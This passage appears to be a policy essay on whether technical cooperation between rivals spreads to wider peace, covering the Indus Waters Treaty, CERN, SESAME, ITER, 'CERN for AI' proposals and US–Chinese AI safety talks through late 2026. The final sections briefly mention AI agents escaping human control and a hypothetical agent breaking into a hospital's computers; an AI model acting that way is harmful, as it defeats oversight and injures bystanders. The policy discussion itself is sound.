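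The treaty is a clear case of encapsulation, although its negotiators allowed for further cooperation. AquaPedia's *Indus Waters Treaty* lists an article on "Future Co-operation", which lets the two countries build drainage and other engineering works together if both agree, but they have never built any. New problems, such as melting glaciers and the overuse of groundwater, have given them reasons to widen the treaty. However, any change requires both governments' consent, and each has feared losing water in a new negotiation.

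### The commission in wartime

India and Pakistan fought over Kashmir in 1965, over the independence of Bangladesh in 1971 and in the mountains near Kargil in 1999. India kept paying its instalments towards Pakistan's new canals during the 1965 war. The two countries had no diplomatic relations from 1971 to 1976 but kept the treaty in operation. By May 2022 the commissioners had held 118 meetings, an average of almost two a year.

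The treaty also restrained India's conduct. After Pakistan objected to the Salal dam on the Chenab, India agreed in 1978 to lower its spillway gates and close its low-level outlets. In 1987 it stopped work on the Tulbul project, a barrage on the Jhelum, after another objection. These limits came from rules the two governments had accepted in 1960 rather than from the commission's work. The foreign ministries had to step in to reach the Salal agreement after the commissioners failed to settle the matter. There was no comparable restraint on weapons. Both countries tested nuclear bombs in May 1998 while their commissioners continued to exchange river data.

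The wars were also a weaker test of the treaty than they seem. All three were short, and India lacked the reservoirs to hold back the western rivers for long, so it gave up little military advantage by complying. In *Questioning the Water Wars Rationale* (2002), Undala Alam attributes the cooperation to both countries' interest in a secure long-term water supply, which they could not get by fighting. This explains why the treaty could last without any improvement in their other relations. It also suggests that the treaty would become less secure once India had what it wanted from the eastern rivers and could build more on the western ones.

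### The dispute over how to settle disputes

From the 2000s, India built more power stations on the western rivers, and Pakistan more often asked outsiders to settle disputes. In 2007 a neutral expert largely approved India's design for the Baglihar dam on the Chenab, including its gates. In 2013 a Court of Arbitration let India divert water through the Kishenganga power station but required it to leave a minimum flow in the river. The court also barred India from emptying the reservoirs of future stations to flush out silt. Each country won something, and both accepted the results.

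The next case damaged the treaty's procedure for settling disputes. In 2015 Pakistan asked for a neutral expert to examine Kishenganga and a planned station at Ratle, but it changed its mind and began arbitration in August 2016. India asked for a neutral expert that October. The World Bank paused both processes because it feared contradictory rulings. According to *Indus Waters Treaty, 1960* (2022), from a Pakistani policy institute, the pause lasted almost six years and did Pakistan "irreparable damage". In October 2022 the Bank let both cases go ahead, but India took part only in the one before the neutral expert.

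India objects that one country cannot start arbitration alone. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) sets out the argument that either commissioner may send a "difference" to a neutral expert, but it becomes a "dispute" only if both commissioners agree or the expert says so. The Indian Embassy in Thimphu's *The Indus waters treaty* (2026) gives a similar analysis. Pakistan replied that no request for an expert was before the commission when it chose arbitration, so nothing prevented a Court from being formed. In July 2023, the Court ruled that it had jurisdiction.

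By then India had also asked to renegotiate the whole treaty, and the commission had stopped meeting. Cooperation was therefore in serious trouble two years before the attack that led India to suspend the treaty.

### India's suspension and the Court's rulings

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, which denied any role. The next day India placed the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. The two countries exchanged air and missile strikes from 7 to 10 May, then agreed on a ceasefire, but India kept the treaty suspended.

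The Court continued without India. It consists of five arbitrators under the American lawyer Sean Murphy. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which many news reports confuse with it, serves only as its secretariat. In June 2025 the Court ruled that India's announcement did not end its jurisdiction. In August it interpreted the treaty as generally requiring India to "let flow" the western rivers, with only narrow exceptions. An award on 15 May 2026 dealt with pondage, the water a hydropower station may hold in reserve. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026), India must base its calculations on how a station will actually operate, and may not choose assumptions that inflate the reserve.

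The Court ruled on the suspension itself on 31 August 2026. India had not appeared at the April hearing (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing*, 2026), so the arbitrators took its arguments from official letters and public statements. They also considered other grounds that India might have raised. The table below summarises their reasoning, as reported in ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026).

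| Possible ground for suspension | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| India's sovereignty | Sovereign states must keep their treaties. |
| Pakistan's refusal to renegotiate | The treaty creates no duty to negotiate changes, and Pakistan had shown some willingness to discuss them. |
| Pakistan's objections and legal cases | The treaty allows Pakistan to object and to start proceedings. |
| Pakistan's alleged support for terrorism | Even if true, this would not breach a treaty about water, and it had not stopped India from building power stations. |
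| Changes in population, energy needs, technology, security and climate | The changes were foreseeable, or were not central to the original agreement, or did not radically alter India's duties. |
| Armed conflict | No such conflict existed at the time of the ruling, and a treaty of this kind continues during one. |
| A lawful countermeasure against Pakistan | India had not met the conditions for one. |

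In a unanimous decision, the arbitrators held that the treaty remains fully in force and that only a new agreement between both countries can end it. They also ordered India not to pour concrete above certain levels in parts of the Ratle dam until 90 days after the neutral expert's decision, which they expect in July 2027. But Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reports that they refused two of Pakistan's five requests, including one for a declaration that India was building at its own risk.

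Pakistan has the stronger legal argument on suspension, since the treaty has no clause that allows it. India's objection to the Court's formation is more serious, although the Court has rejected it. The answer on terrorism is legally tidy but does not address India's political complaint. The treaty's preamble refers to "a spirit of goodwill and friendship", and Indian leaders ask why they should honour it with a government they accuse of sponsoring attacks on their citizens. The Court also cannot enforce its orders. India called it "illegally constituted" and, according to The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026), said its rulings would have "no effect" on Indian projects.

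### The rivers in late 2026

India has stopped regularly exchanging river and flood data with Pakistan. In August 2025 it warned Pakistan of coming floods, but it did so through its diplomats in Islamabad and called the warning a humanitarian gesture. *India Froze the Indus Treaty. Now the Water Itself Is the Weapon* (2026), published in the online newsletter Global Rift, reports that India has also flushed silt from the Salal and Baglihar reservoirs without giving notice. Even a short interruption in flow can hurt farmers at sowing time, and a sudden release can flood land downstream.

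India still cannot cut off the western rivers. It can use little more of their water without new reservoirs (Hindustan Times, *17 months after abeyance*, 2026), and large-scale storage or diversion remains years away (Vatsa, *India-Pakistan Water Row*, 2026). India's plans include a tunnel to carry about 1.9 million acre-feet a year from the Chenab into the Beas. That is only 1.4 per cent of the western rivers' annual flow, but the tunnel would permanently divert water from a river that the treaty gave to Pakistan. India has also revived the Tulbul project, which it halted in 1987.

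Neither government has changed its position since the ruling. At an Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering of Security Council members, Pakistan accused India on 18 November 2026 of using water as a weapon, according to Radio Pakistan's *Pakistan calls for equitable governance of natural resources* (2026). Two days later a Pakistani minister, Musadik Malik, arrived in New Delhi for a regional forum. India's foreign ministry said that day that there was "absolutely no change" in its position, according to The Hitavada's *With Pak minister at SCO, India says its IWT position unchanged* (2026). Malik, who had threatened in June to "cut off that hand" which took Pakistan's water, offered to discuss the treaty if India invited him to formal talks, according to The New Indian Express's *Pak minister seeks India's invitation for talks on Indus Waters Treaty* (2026).

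### Does water cooperation improve wider relations?

Governments cooperate over rivers more often than they fight. Shira Yoffe, Aaron Wolf and Mark Giordano (2003) collected 1,831 international events over shared fresh water between 1948 and 1999. They classed 1,228 as cooperative, 507 as hostile and 96 as neutral, and found no formal war over water. The count includes statements as well as agreements. It shows how governments usually handle water, but not whether cooperation over water improves their other relations.

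Marit Brochmann's *Signing River Treaties* (2012) found that signing a river treaty leads states to cooperate more over the river. Brochmann tried to separate this effect from the fact that states already on good terms are more likely to sign. The finding supports the claim that technical cooperation can sustain itself, but the study measured cooperation over rivers, so it is limited evidence about peace in general. Jaroslav Tir and Douglas Stinnett's *Weathering Climate Change* (2012) found that water scarcity raised the risk of military conflict between states that share a river, and that treaties with stronger institutions, such as commissions and procedures for settling disputes, reduced this risk. The Indus treaty has both, which makes its breakdown more worrying.

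Tobias Ide and Adrien Detges (2018) tested the wider claim in *International Water Cooperation and Environmental Peacemaking*. They used data on pairs of states from the 1950s to 2006, and a scale of relations that runs from severe rivalry to a close community in which war is unthinkable. Pairs with more friendly dealings over water in the previous ten years were more likely to move towards the peaceful end of the scale. The link was weaker for states in acute conflict with each other, so the finding is less encouraging for countries like India and Pakistan.

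As with shared memberships of international organisations, causation may run the other way, because governments that already intend to improve relations may begin with something easy, such as water. Looking back over ten years reduces this problem but does not remove it, since a thaw can last longer. In a separate study of rivals, *Does Environmental Peacemaking Between States Work?* (2018), Ide found that environmental agreements helped reconciliation mainly where other conditions were present, such as domestic political stability and reconciliation already under way. India and Pakistan have had several thaws since 1960, but none lasted long enough for the commission's work to add much to it.

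### Whether isolation protected the treaty

The treaty may have lasted for 65 years because it was so limited. The commissioners did not have to resolve the Kashmir dispute or like each other, and leaders could leave them alone because their work threatened nothing else. More ambitious cooperation was not available, since the engineers had failed to agree on a joint plan in the early 1950s. Had India and Pakistan shared dams and canals, each war would also have raised the question of who controlled them.

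The other reading is that this isolation left the treaty with nobody to defend it when the political climate changed. No Indian company or farming association depended on the commission, which had no staff of its own to argue for it. India had largely finished the dams and canals it needed on the eastern rivers, so by 2025 it saw the treaty mainly as a set of limits. Many politicians in Indian-administered Kashmir had long wanted to scrap or revise it because it restricted their use of rivers running through their valleys. Hundreds of millions of people in Pakistan did depend on the treaty, but they had no influence in New Delhi.

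Both readings are partly right, because isolation protected the treaty while both governments gained from it and became a weakness when India's gains shrank. Even so, a larger group of defenders might not have saved it. Most large British businesses opposed Brexit and lost, and public anger in India after the Pahalgam attack was far greater than British voters' anger at the European Union. Joint dams that supplied electricity to Indian cities would have given India something to lose, which matters more than whether the two countries' engineers trusted each other. Rivals that only exchange test results on AI systems they develop separately would have as little to lose as India did.

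## CERN, SESAME and ITER

India could suspend the Indus treaty with little harm to itself because it shared no dams or power stations with Pakistan. Large research facilities can make countries more dependent on each other, since the partners build one machine and all of them need it to work. Three such facilities brought together countries that were or had been enemies. CERN, near Geneva, runs the world's largest particle accelerator. SESAME, in Jordan, produces intense X-rays for scientists from the Middle East. ITER, in southern France, is an experimental fusion reactor that Russia, the United States, China and four other members are building together.

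### CERN and the Soviet physicists

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, including France, Britain, West Germany and Italy, as well as neutral Switzerland and communist Yugoslavia. Some early supporters wanted to link European unity to the control of nuclear energy. But Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025) explains that the scientists knew nuclear energy research was too useful to armies and industry for governments to share it. They chose particle accelerators, which had little or no direct military use and cost more than any European country was willing to pay alone.

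CERN's founders were already reconciling when they created it. The European Coal and Steel Community had begun work two years earlier, so CERN benefited from a political change that others had started. It did not cooperate with the European Communities until after the Cold War. CERN gained members and built bigger machines but kept to physics, which makes it another case of encapsulation.

CERN's contacts with the Soviet Union began at a conference in Geneva in 1955, where Soviet delegates informally proposed joining and CERN's scientists turned them down. The next year the Soviet Union and ten other communist countries founded their own laboratory, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, at Dubna near Moscow. In July 1960 three Dubna physicists came to CERN for six months, and two CERN researchers later went to Dubna.

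The exchange grew when the Soviet Union built a more powerful accelerator near Serpukhov. In 1967 it reached 76 billion electronvolts, well over twice the energy of CERN's best machine. CERN agreed that year to supply equipment for extracting and sorting the particles, and its physicists got access to the accelerator. In *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*, Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto show that competition drove much of this cooperation. One CERN engineer argued that Serpukhov would let Europeans work at high energies before a planned American accelerator was ready.

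Western export controls were an obstacle, but Swiss officials interpreted them loosely. The United States blocked the export of a laser, and the Serpukhov staff had to find a replacement. The work continued after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968. CERN's managers still watched the political climate closely, and in 1974 they put off renewing the exchange agreements to see how the Helsinki talks between East and West would turn out.

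Physicists tried to expand these exchanges. In 1971 Americans, Europeans and Soviets met in Morges, near Geneva, to discuss jointly building a "world accelerator". Three years later Robert Wilson, who directed the main American accelerator laboratory, proposed merging it with CERN and Serpukhov under a single council. Neither plan succeeded. According to Hof and colleagues, the physicists wanted higher energies while their governments wanted an advantage over other countries. Accelerators had no direct military use, but they brought enough prestige that the superpowers would not share one.

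### Russia's exit and the Dubna exception

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN. The CERN Council, which represents the member states, suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks. In December 2023 it decided not to renew the five-year cooperation agreement with Russia, which ended on 30 November 2024.

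Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 90 of the scientists found posts at institutes elsewhere in Europe or in the United States and could stay. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs and 50 million francs' worth of promised equipment, which CERN could afford on an annual budget of more than a billion francs. Removing Russia was also easier because it had already delivered some of its most distinctive contributions, including detector parts made from over a million old brass shell casings from the Soviet navy.

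CERN kept its agreement with Dubna, although Russia provides nearly 80 per cent of the institute's budget and 93 per cent of its staff. CERN treats Dubna as an international organisation. CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) also notes that the agreement renews automatically every five years unless one side gives six months' notice. Opponents therefore had to win a vote to end it. In June 2024 they failed to get the two-thirds majority they needed, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*. Many countries abstained, and only Hungary clearly opposed exclusion.

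Ukraine's delegate objected that some of Dubna's research had military uses. President Vladimir Putin had visited the institute that month and praised joint work by science and industry as crucial to Russia's security. CERN's convention forbids it to concern itself with "work for military requirements", and a CERN spokesperson replied that all its collaborations were peaceful. Very little of the collaboration with Dubna remains. Existing work can continue, but Dubna scientists who were not already involved cannot join it, and CERN and Dubna cannot start new projects together.

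### How SESAME's members share a light source

Two physicists, Sergio Fubini of Italy and Eliezer Rabinovici of Israel, came up with the idea for SESAME over a meal at CERN, where they wondered whether CERN's model could work in the Middle East. Egyptian and Israeli officials backed Arab–Israeli scientific cooperation at a meeting in Dahab, Egypt, in 1995, when people still had hope for the Israeli–Palestinian peace process. Germany later donated an old light source from Berlin. Engineers used parts of it to feed electrons into a new ring, which opened in Jordan in May 2017.

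Electrons travel around the 133-metre ring at almost the speed of light. They give off intense X-rays and infrared light when magnets bend their path. Channels called beamlines carry the light to separate experiments, where scientists use it to study subjects such as battery materials, breast cancer and ancient teeth. Teams apply for time and bring their own samples. An Iranian team and an Israeli team can therefore use the same machine without working on the same problem or showing each other their data, which requires much less trust than designing an experiment together.

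SESAME's eight members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinian Authority and Turkey. Money has been short from the start. *SESAME* (Lausi, Gillies and Heuer, 2025), a profile by people who help to run the laboratory and a colleague at CERN, reports that Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each pledged $5 million towards construction in 2012. Iran has still not managed to pay. The pledges encouraged the European Union to add €5 million and Italy €1 million. European countries also supplied most of the equipment for the first beamlines. The first beamline paid for by a member, Turkey, opened only in December 2025.

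Scientists want to use SESAME. In its first eight years of calls for proposals, it received 1,038 from 45 countries, and recent rounds have drawn about 150 each. Between 50 and 60 per cent of proposals receive time on the machine. By March 2025 the work had led to 133 publications. But Pakistan has said it is inclined to leave, and the members have put so little into the machine that they would lose little by leaving.

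### SESAME and the region's wars

Bomb attacks in Tehran in 2010 killed two Iranian physicists who had taken part in SESAME, Masoud Alimohammadi in January and Majid Shahriari in November. Iran blamed Israel, a fellow member, but stayed in the project. Israel did not accept responsibility. The killings show that a shared laboratory gives its participants little protection when a government sees their other work as a threat.

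The laboratory also kept operating after the war in Gaza began in October 2023. Harvard Magazine's *A Ray of Light amid Middle East Devastation* describes Israelis and Palestinians doing research there while air strikes continued. Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025, and the United States and Israel began a larger war against Iran in February 2026. In July 2026 Iran struck Jordan, which hosts the laboratory. According to L'Orient Today's *EU aviation agency adds Jordan to no-fly warning list as fighting continues* (2026), European regulators told airlines to stay out of Jordanian airspace. They later revised the warning and extended it to 16 November.

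SESAME's institutions have survived so far. Its Council met in May 2026 at a European light source in Grenoble, France, and the host's announcement still listed both Iran and Israel as SESAME members (ESRF, 2026). The experiments may have suffered more. In December 2025, SESAME expected a round of experiments to begin in October 2026 (SESAME, 2025), but it later invited proposals for a round starting in January 2027. The war is a likely cause, though SESAME gave no reason.

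No wider agreement has come from this work. Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979 and Jordan did so in 1994, both before SESAME existed. Iran and Pakistan did not recognise Israel when they joined and still do not. Lausi and colleagues concede that the laboratory's second aim, bringing the region's countries together for peaceful ends, "remains elusive". SESAME may have changed how some scientists see each other, but it gave them no influence over the decisions that led to war.

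### From the Geneva summit to ITER

ITER's magnets will hold a ring of gas much hotter than the centre of the sun, so that hydrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. The machine should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, but it will not generate electricity.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev called for wider cooperation on fusion at their Geneva summit in November 1985. Scientists had been working towards this for years, and ITER describes the summit as the "decisive political push". The European Community and Japan joined the two superpowers in designing a reactor. The United States left in 1999, when the partners had a design but had built nothing, and returned in 2003. China, South Korea and India also joined, and the seven members signed an agreement to build ITER in Paris on 21 November 2006.

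The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap their medium-range missiles, but they had been negotiating over those missiles since 1981, and joint fusion work had hardly begun. Better relations made both the missile and fusion agreements possible. ITER has had no visible effect on arms control since then either. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, while the two countries were still building the reactor together.

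### Contributions in kind

ITER's members contribute mostly by making parts, which account for about 90 per cent of the machine, according to slides from the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026). The European Union is responsible for five elevenths of the project and each of the other six members for one eleventh. The members chose to make parts rather than just send money to France because they wanted their own industries to learn how to build a fusion reactor.

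This arrangement also makes a member hard to remove. If everyone paid in cash and one of the six smaller contributors left, the others could cover its one-eleventh share by each paying 10 per cent more. But if that member was making a magnet, the reactor could not run until someone else had designed, built and tested a replacement. The others might also need a new factory, like the one Russia set up in Glazov to make superconducting material for the project.

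Russia's other parts include switching equipment for the magnets, devices that heat the gas with microwaves, and panels for the reactor's inner wall. It also made the top one of the six large ring-shaped magnets that control the gas's shape and position. The magnet left St Petersburg by ship in November 2022, more than eight months into the war in Ukraine. Russia has also kept paying its smaller cash share. It paid €2.8 million in 2024, bringing its total to €133 million, compared with €110 million from the United States (ITER, 2025).

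The founding agreement adds legal protection. A member other than the European host may withdraw after ten years but must still pay its share of construction. In 2025 members of the European Parliament asked how to reduce ITER's dependence on Russia. The EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, replied that a country can leave only by its own choice, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. ITER's relations with Russia have since become closer. ITER (2026) reported that its director-general signed a research agreement in St Petersburg on 4 June 2026 with the Kurchatov Institute, which developed the first Soviet atomic bomb.

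Many European governments excluded Russia from CERN but kept it in ITER during the war in Ukraine. Russia was a full member of ITER and was still making parts that the other members needed, whereas at CERN it had a renewable agreement and supplied a small share of a machine that already worked. Money already spent cannot explain the difference, since it did not save the US–Soviet magnetohydrodynamics project in 1980. A partner is less likely to be excluded when the work is unfinished and nobody else can supply what the project still needs. Russia's position in ITER should weaken as it delivers its remaining parts, although the other members may still want it for repairs and spares.

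Contributions in kind have made ITER slower and more expensive, since factories on three continents must make parts that fit together almost perfectly. Engineers have had to repair major components that arrived with defects. The members planned to start the machine in 2025, but Nuclear Engineering International now reports that substantial research is planned to start in 2034 and full operation in 2039. Governments can tolerate such delays because none of them expects fusion to change the balance of power soon.

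### Proposals for a CERN for AI

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has often suggested a similar approach to AI. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (New Savanna, 2026) reports that he said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if all the other leading companies agreed to one. He added that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AI approached human-level abilities. Others have proposed a "CERN for AI", but use the name for very different organisations.

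Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wants an international laboratory that would develop AI for civilian use and in time become the leading developer. He admits in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the idea is far from ready for governments to adopt. *CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European laboratory that would build its own advanced models and make Europe more independent. The think tank estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. This plan is closer than Brundage's to the original CERN, which European countries built partly to catch up with American physics. A European laboratory could help Europe, but it would add a competitor to the AI race.

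An AI laboratory that included both the United States and China would lack most of what has protected the physics projects. CERN's founders could leave reactors out and still do the research they wanted. AI developers cannot separate civilian from military work in this way, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a hospital protect its computers or help an army attack someone else's. Cost would not force the two countries to cooperate either, since companies in both can already pay to develop advanced models without foreign partners.

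A trained model is also easy to copy. If Russia left ITER, it could not take the reactor home, but a government that left an AI laboratory with a copy of its best model would keep most of what the partners had made. The members could prevent this by keeping the model on guarded computers and letting visiting scientists use it there, much as SESAME allocates time on its beamlines. They would then have to agree on where to put the computers, because the host government could seize them and gain a military advantage, which no one worries France will do with ITER.

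Contributions in kind would create less mutual dependence than they do at ITER. One member might supply chips and another electricity or engineers, but chips, like the brass in CERN's detector, keep working after their supplier has left. The members could increase their dependence on one another by designing the computers to run only with every government's approval. That would protect the joint laboratory from a sudden seizure, but it would not stop a member from training a stronger model at home.

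The joint laboratory would restrain its members only if they also limited their own national work. The superpowers never did this with accelerators, which mattered far less to their security than AI does. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* similarly objects that any version of the project likely to improve safety much would require companies to pause and merge, which is probably unrealistic. The essay recommends a treaty banning the most dangerous uses and developments, followed by an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It assumes that AI safety suffers more from a lack of enforcement and political will than from a lack of research.

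That objection is strong against a joint laboratory for the most advanced models, but weaker against a smaller one that studied how to test and control models already available to everyone. Such a laboratory would have less military value, so rival governments could share it more easily, as they shared accelerators. Its discoveries might make both countries' systems safer. But both governments would accept the work largely because it left them free to keep racing.

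## US–Chinese cooperation on AI safety since 2019

The American and Chinese governments have discussed the dangers of AI, first through former officials and scholars and since 2024 directly, but they have not tried to build anything together in the field. The talks have led to a statement on nuclear weapons, a plan for a channel to report AI incidents and a reported understanding about military decisions. If spillover explains these steps, they should depend in some way on earlier technical work.

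### Private talks and a glossary

In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security. John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side, and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, led the Chinese side. It was a Track II dialogue, meaning the participants held no government post but often kept their governments informed. They discussed military uses of AI, including the question of which targets AI-enabled weapons should not attack.

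Language was one obstacle. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an American who proposes talks on AI safety may seem to be proposing talks on national security. The group worked out a glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese, which was useful preparation because the test-ban seismologists had lost time arguing over definitions.

In November 2023, the US and Chinese governments signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Two weeks later, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in California and agreed to start government talks on AI. The private dialogue had given officials ideas and contacts, but it had run since 2019 without leading to official talks. By 2023, ChatGPT had also made AI an urgent subject for politicians, and both governments wanted to repair relations after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance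 balloon that February.

### One meeting in Geneva

The two governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two specialists in technology policy, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American delegation. The Chinese delegation included officials from technical ministries, but its leader, Yang Tao, managed relations with the United States as head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

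Functionalists expect specialists who face the same problem to find common ground, but a specialist led only one of the two delegations at the Geneva meeting. The Americans raised the risks of advanced systems and China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their access to the technology. The delegations issued no joint statement and did not meet again while Biden was in office.

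### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at their last meeting, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this commitment in their separate accounts of the meeting, which makes it firmer than a claim by one side. However, it is not a treaty and has no means of verification.

The commitment was originally an American policy. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a human involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar promises that year, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. That September in Seoul, about 60 countries endorsed a document on military AI that called for human control in nuclear decisions. China attended but did not endorse the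 document, though Xi accepted the principle two months later.

Private dialogues may have helped, since American and Chinese experts had discussed nuclear weapons and AI for years and could tell their governments that the commitment was acceptable. The single official meeting in Geneva is a less likely cause. American diplomats had been pressing for the commitment through several channels, and Biden had little time left to get an agreement.

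The commitment to keep humans in control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons required little change from either country, because neither was known to be planning to let a computer launch its missiles. It is narrower than the 2022 American policy, which also covers the information that reaches the president. If an AI early-warning system falsely reported an incoming attack, a president with ten minutes to respond might trust it and order a launch. The decision would still have been under human control, as the commitment requires.

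### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 more than 100 researchers from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety research should cover. They came from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and from universities in the United States and China. The resulting document, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, divides the field into assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

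The document also argues that competitors have reasons to share some safety research. Rival aircraft makers exchange information about accidents because a crash damages confidence in all of them, and AI developers could share methods for measuring dangerous capabilities for a similar reason. The document is good evidence that researchers in the two countries agree on causes and methods, as members of an epistemic community must. However, it does not bind any government, and its research priorities do not limit what either country can build.

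Eighteen months later, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This matches part of the Consensus, but he could easily have taken the idea from American and British government institutes, which had been testing models since before the Singapore meeting.

### The agreements of May and September 2026

Official cooperation resumed when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, the two governments agreed there to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, a benefit that does not depend on reaching an agreement.

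The next step came through trade negotiations. Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York in September to prepare for a summit. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported that economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns. China's commerce ministry later said the two sides had held an AI dialogue under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism", as quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

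Xi then visited Washington, and both governments published what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. But the White House text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to adopt Trump's term. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, still used "AI", so the scholars' glossary had evidently not led the two governments to use the same terms.

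Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The governments also have not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the company would first have to tell its own government, which might hesitate to admit a fault that looked like an attack. Officials in Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the explanation. A low threshold for alerts would give both sides practice at handling such incidents, but would also require them to reveal more about their companies' failures.

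### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Trump publicly warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi publicly called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Trump was more positive about the private conversation. He told NBC that "at least minimum guardrails" would be good, but that he and Xi had not discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he told reporters that he and Xi would work out joint safeguards, according to *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026) from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. In September he had been reluctant to add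 new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Bessent made the more specific claim, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the agreement in several ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human.

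The first of these rules would cover a drone choosing one target, while the last would allow a commander to approve an operation in the morning and let AI systems choose every target for the rest of the day. Bessent also gave only the American account, and Xi's public call for human control was much more general. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

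The understanding applies the principle of the 2024 nuclear statement to other weapons, but both governments had accepted versions of that principle before then. American military policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012, and in 2021 China told the United Nations that weapons should remain under human control. The leaders could therefore have reached the understanding without any earlier talks between their experts.

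It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes still described the talks as due. English-language coverage up to early December apparently contains no report of a separate round or any document from one. The governments may have treated the leaders' conversation as the November round, or held a meeting without announcing it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

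### Trade, alarm and the two presidents

The 2026 agreements could have owed little to earlier technical work. Both leaders may have made them because they wanted stable trade. Bessent and He, who prepared the AI agreement, were also negotiating tariffs, and the September summit extended a truce in the trade war by two months. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so an AI dialogue was an easy way to show progress.

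Alarm about AI also helps explain why the two governments wanted a channel for incidents in particular. Before the September summit, Bessent named AI agents that escape human control among the risks the two sides wanted to discuss, according to 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). Prominent figures in technology and politics had been calling for stricter rules for weeks. That wave of concern cannot explain why the talks started, because the governments had already agreed in May to talk.

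The presidents' personal relationship mattered too. Bessent said the dialogue had begun "at President Trump's direction" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). In the same speech, he said the relationship between Trump and Xi defined US–Chinese relations (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Cooperation that depends on two men can end when either leaves office or changes his mind. Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, however, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make the present stability more durable.

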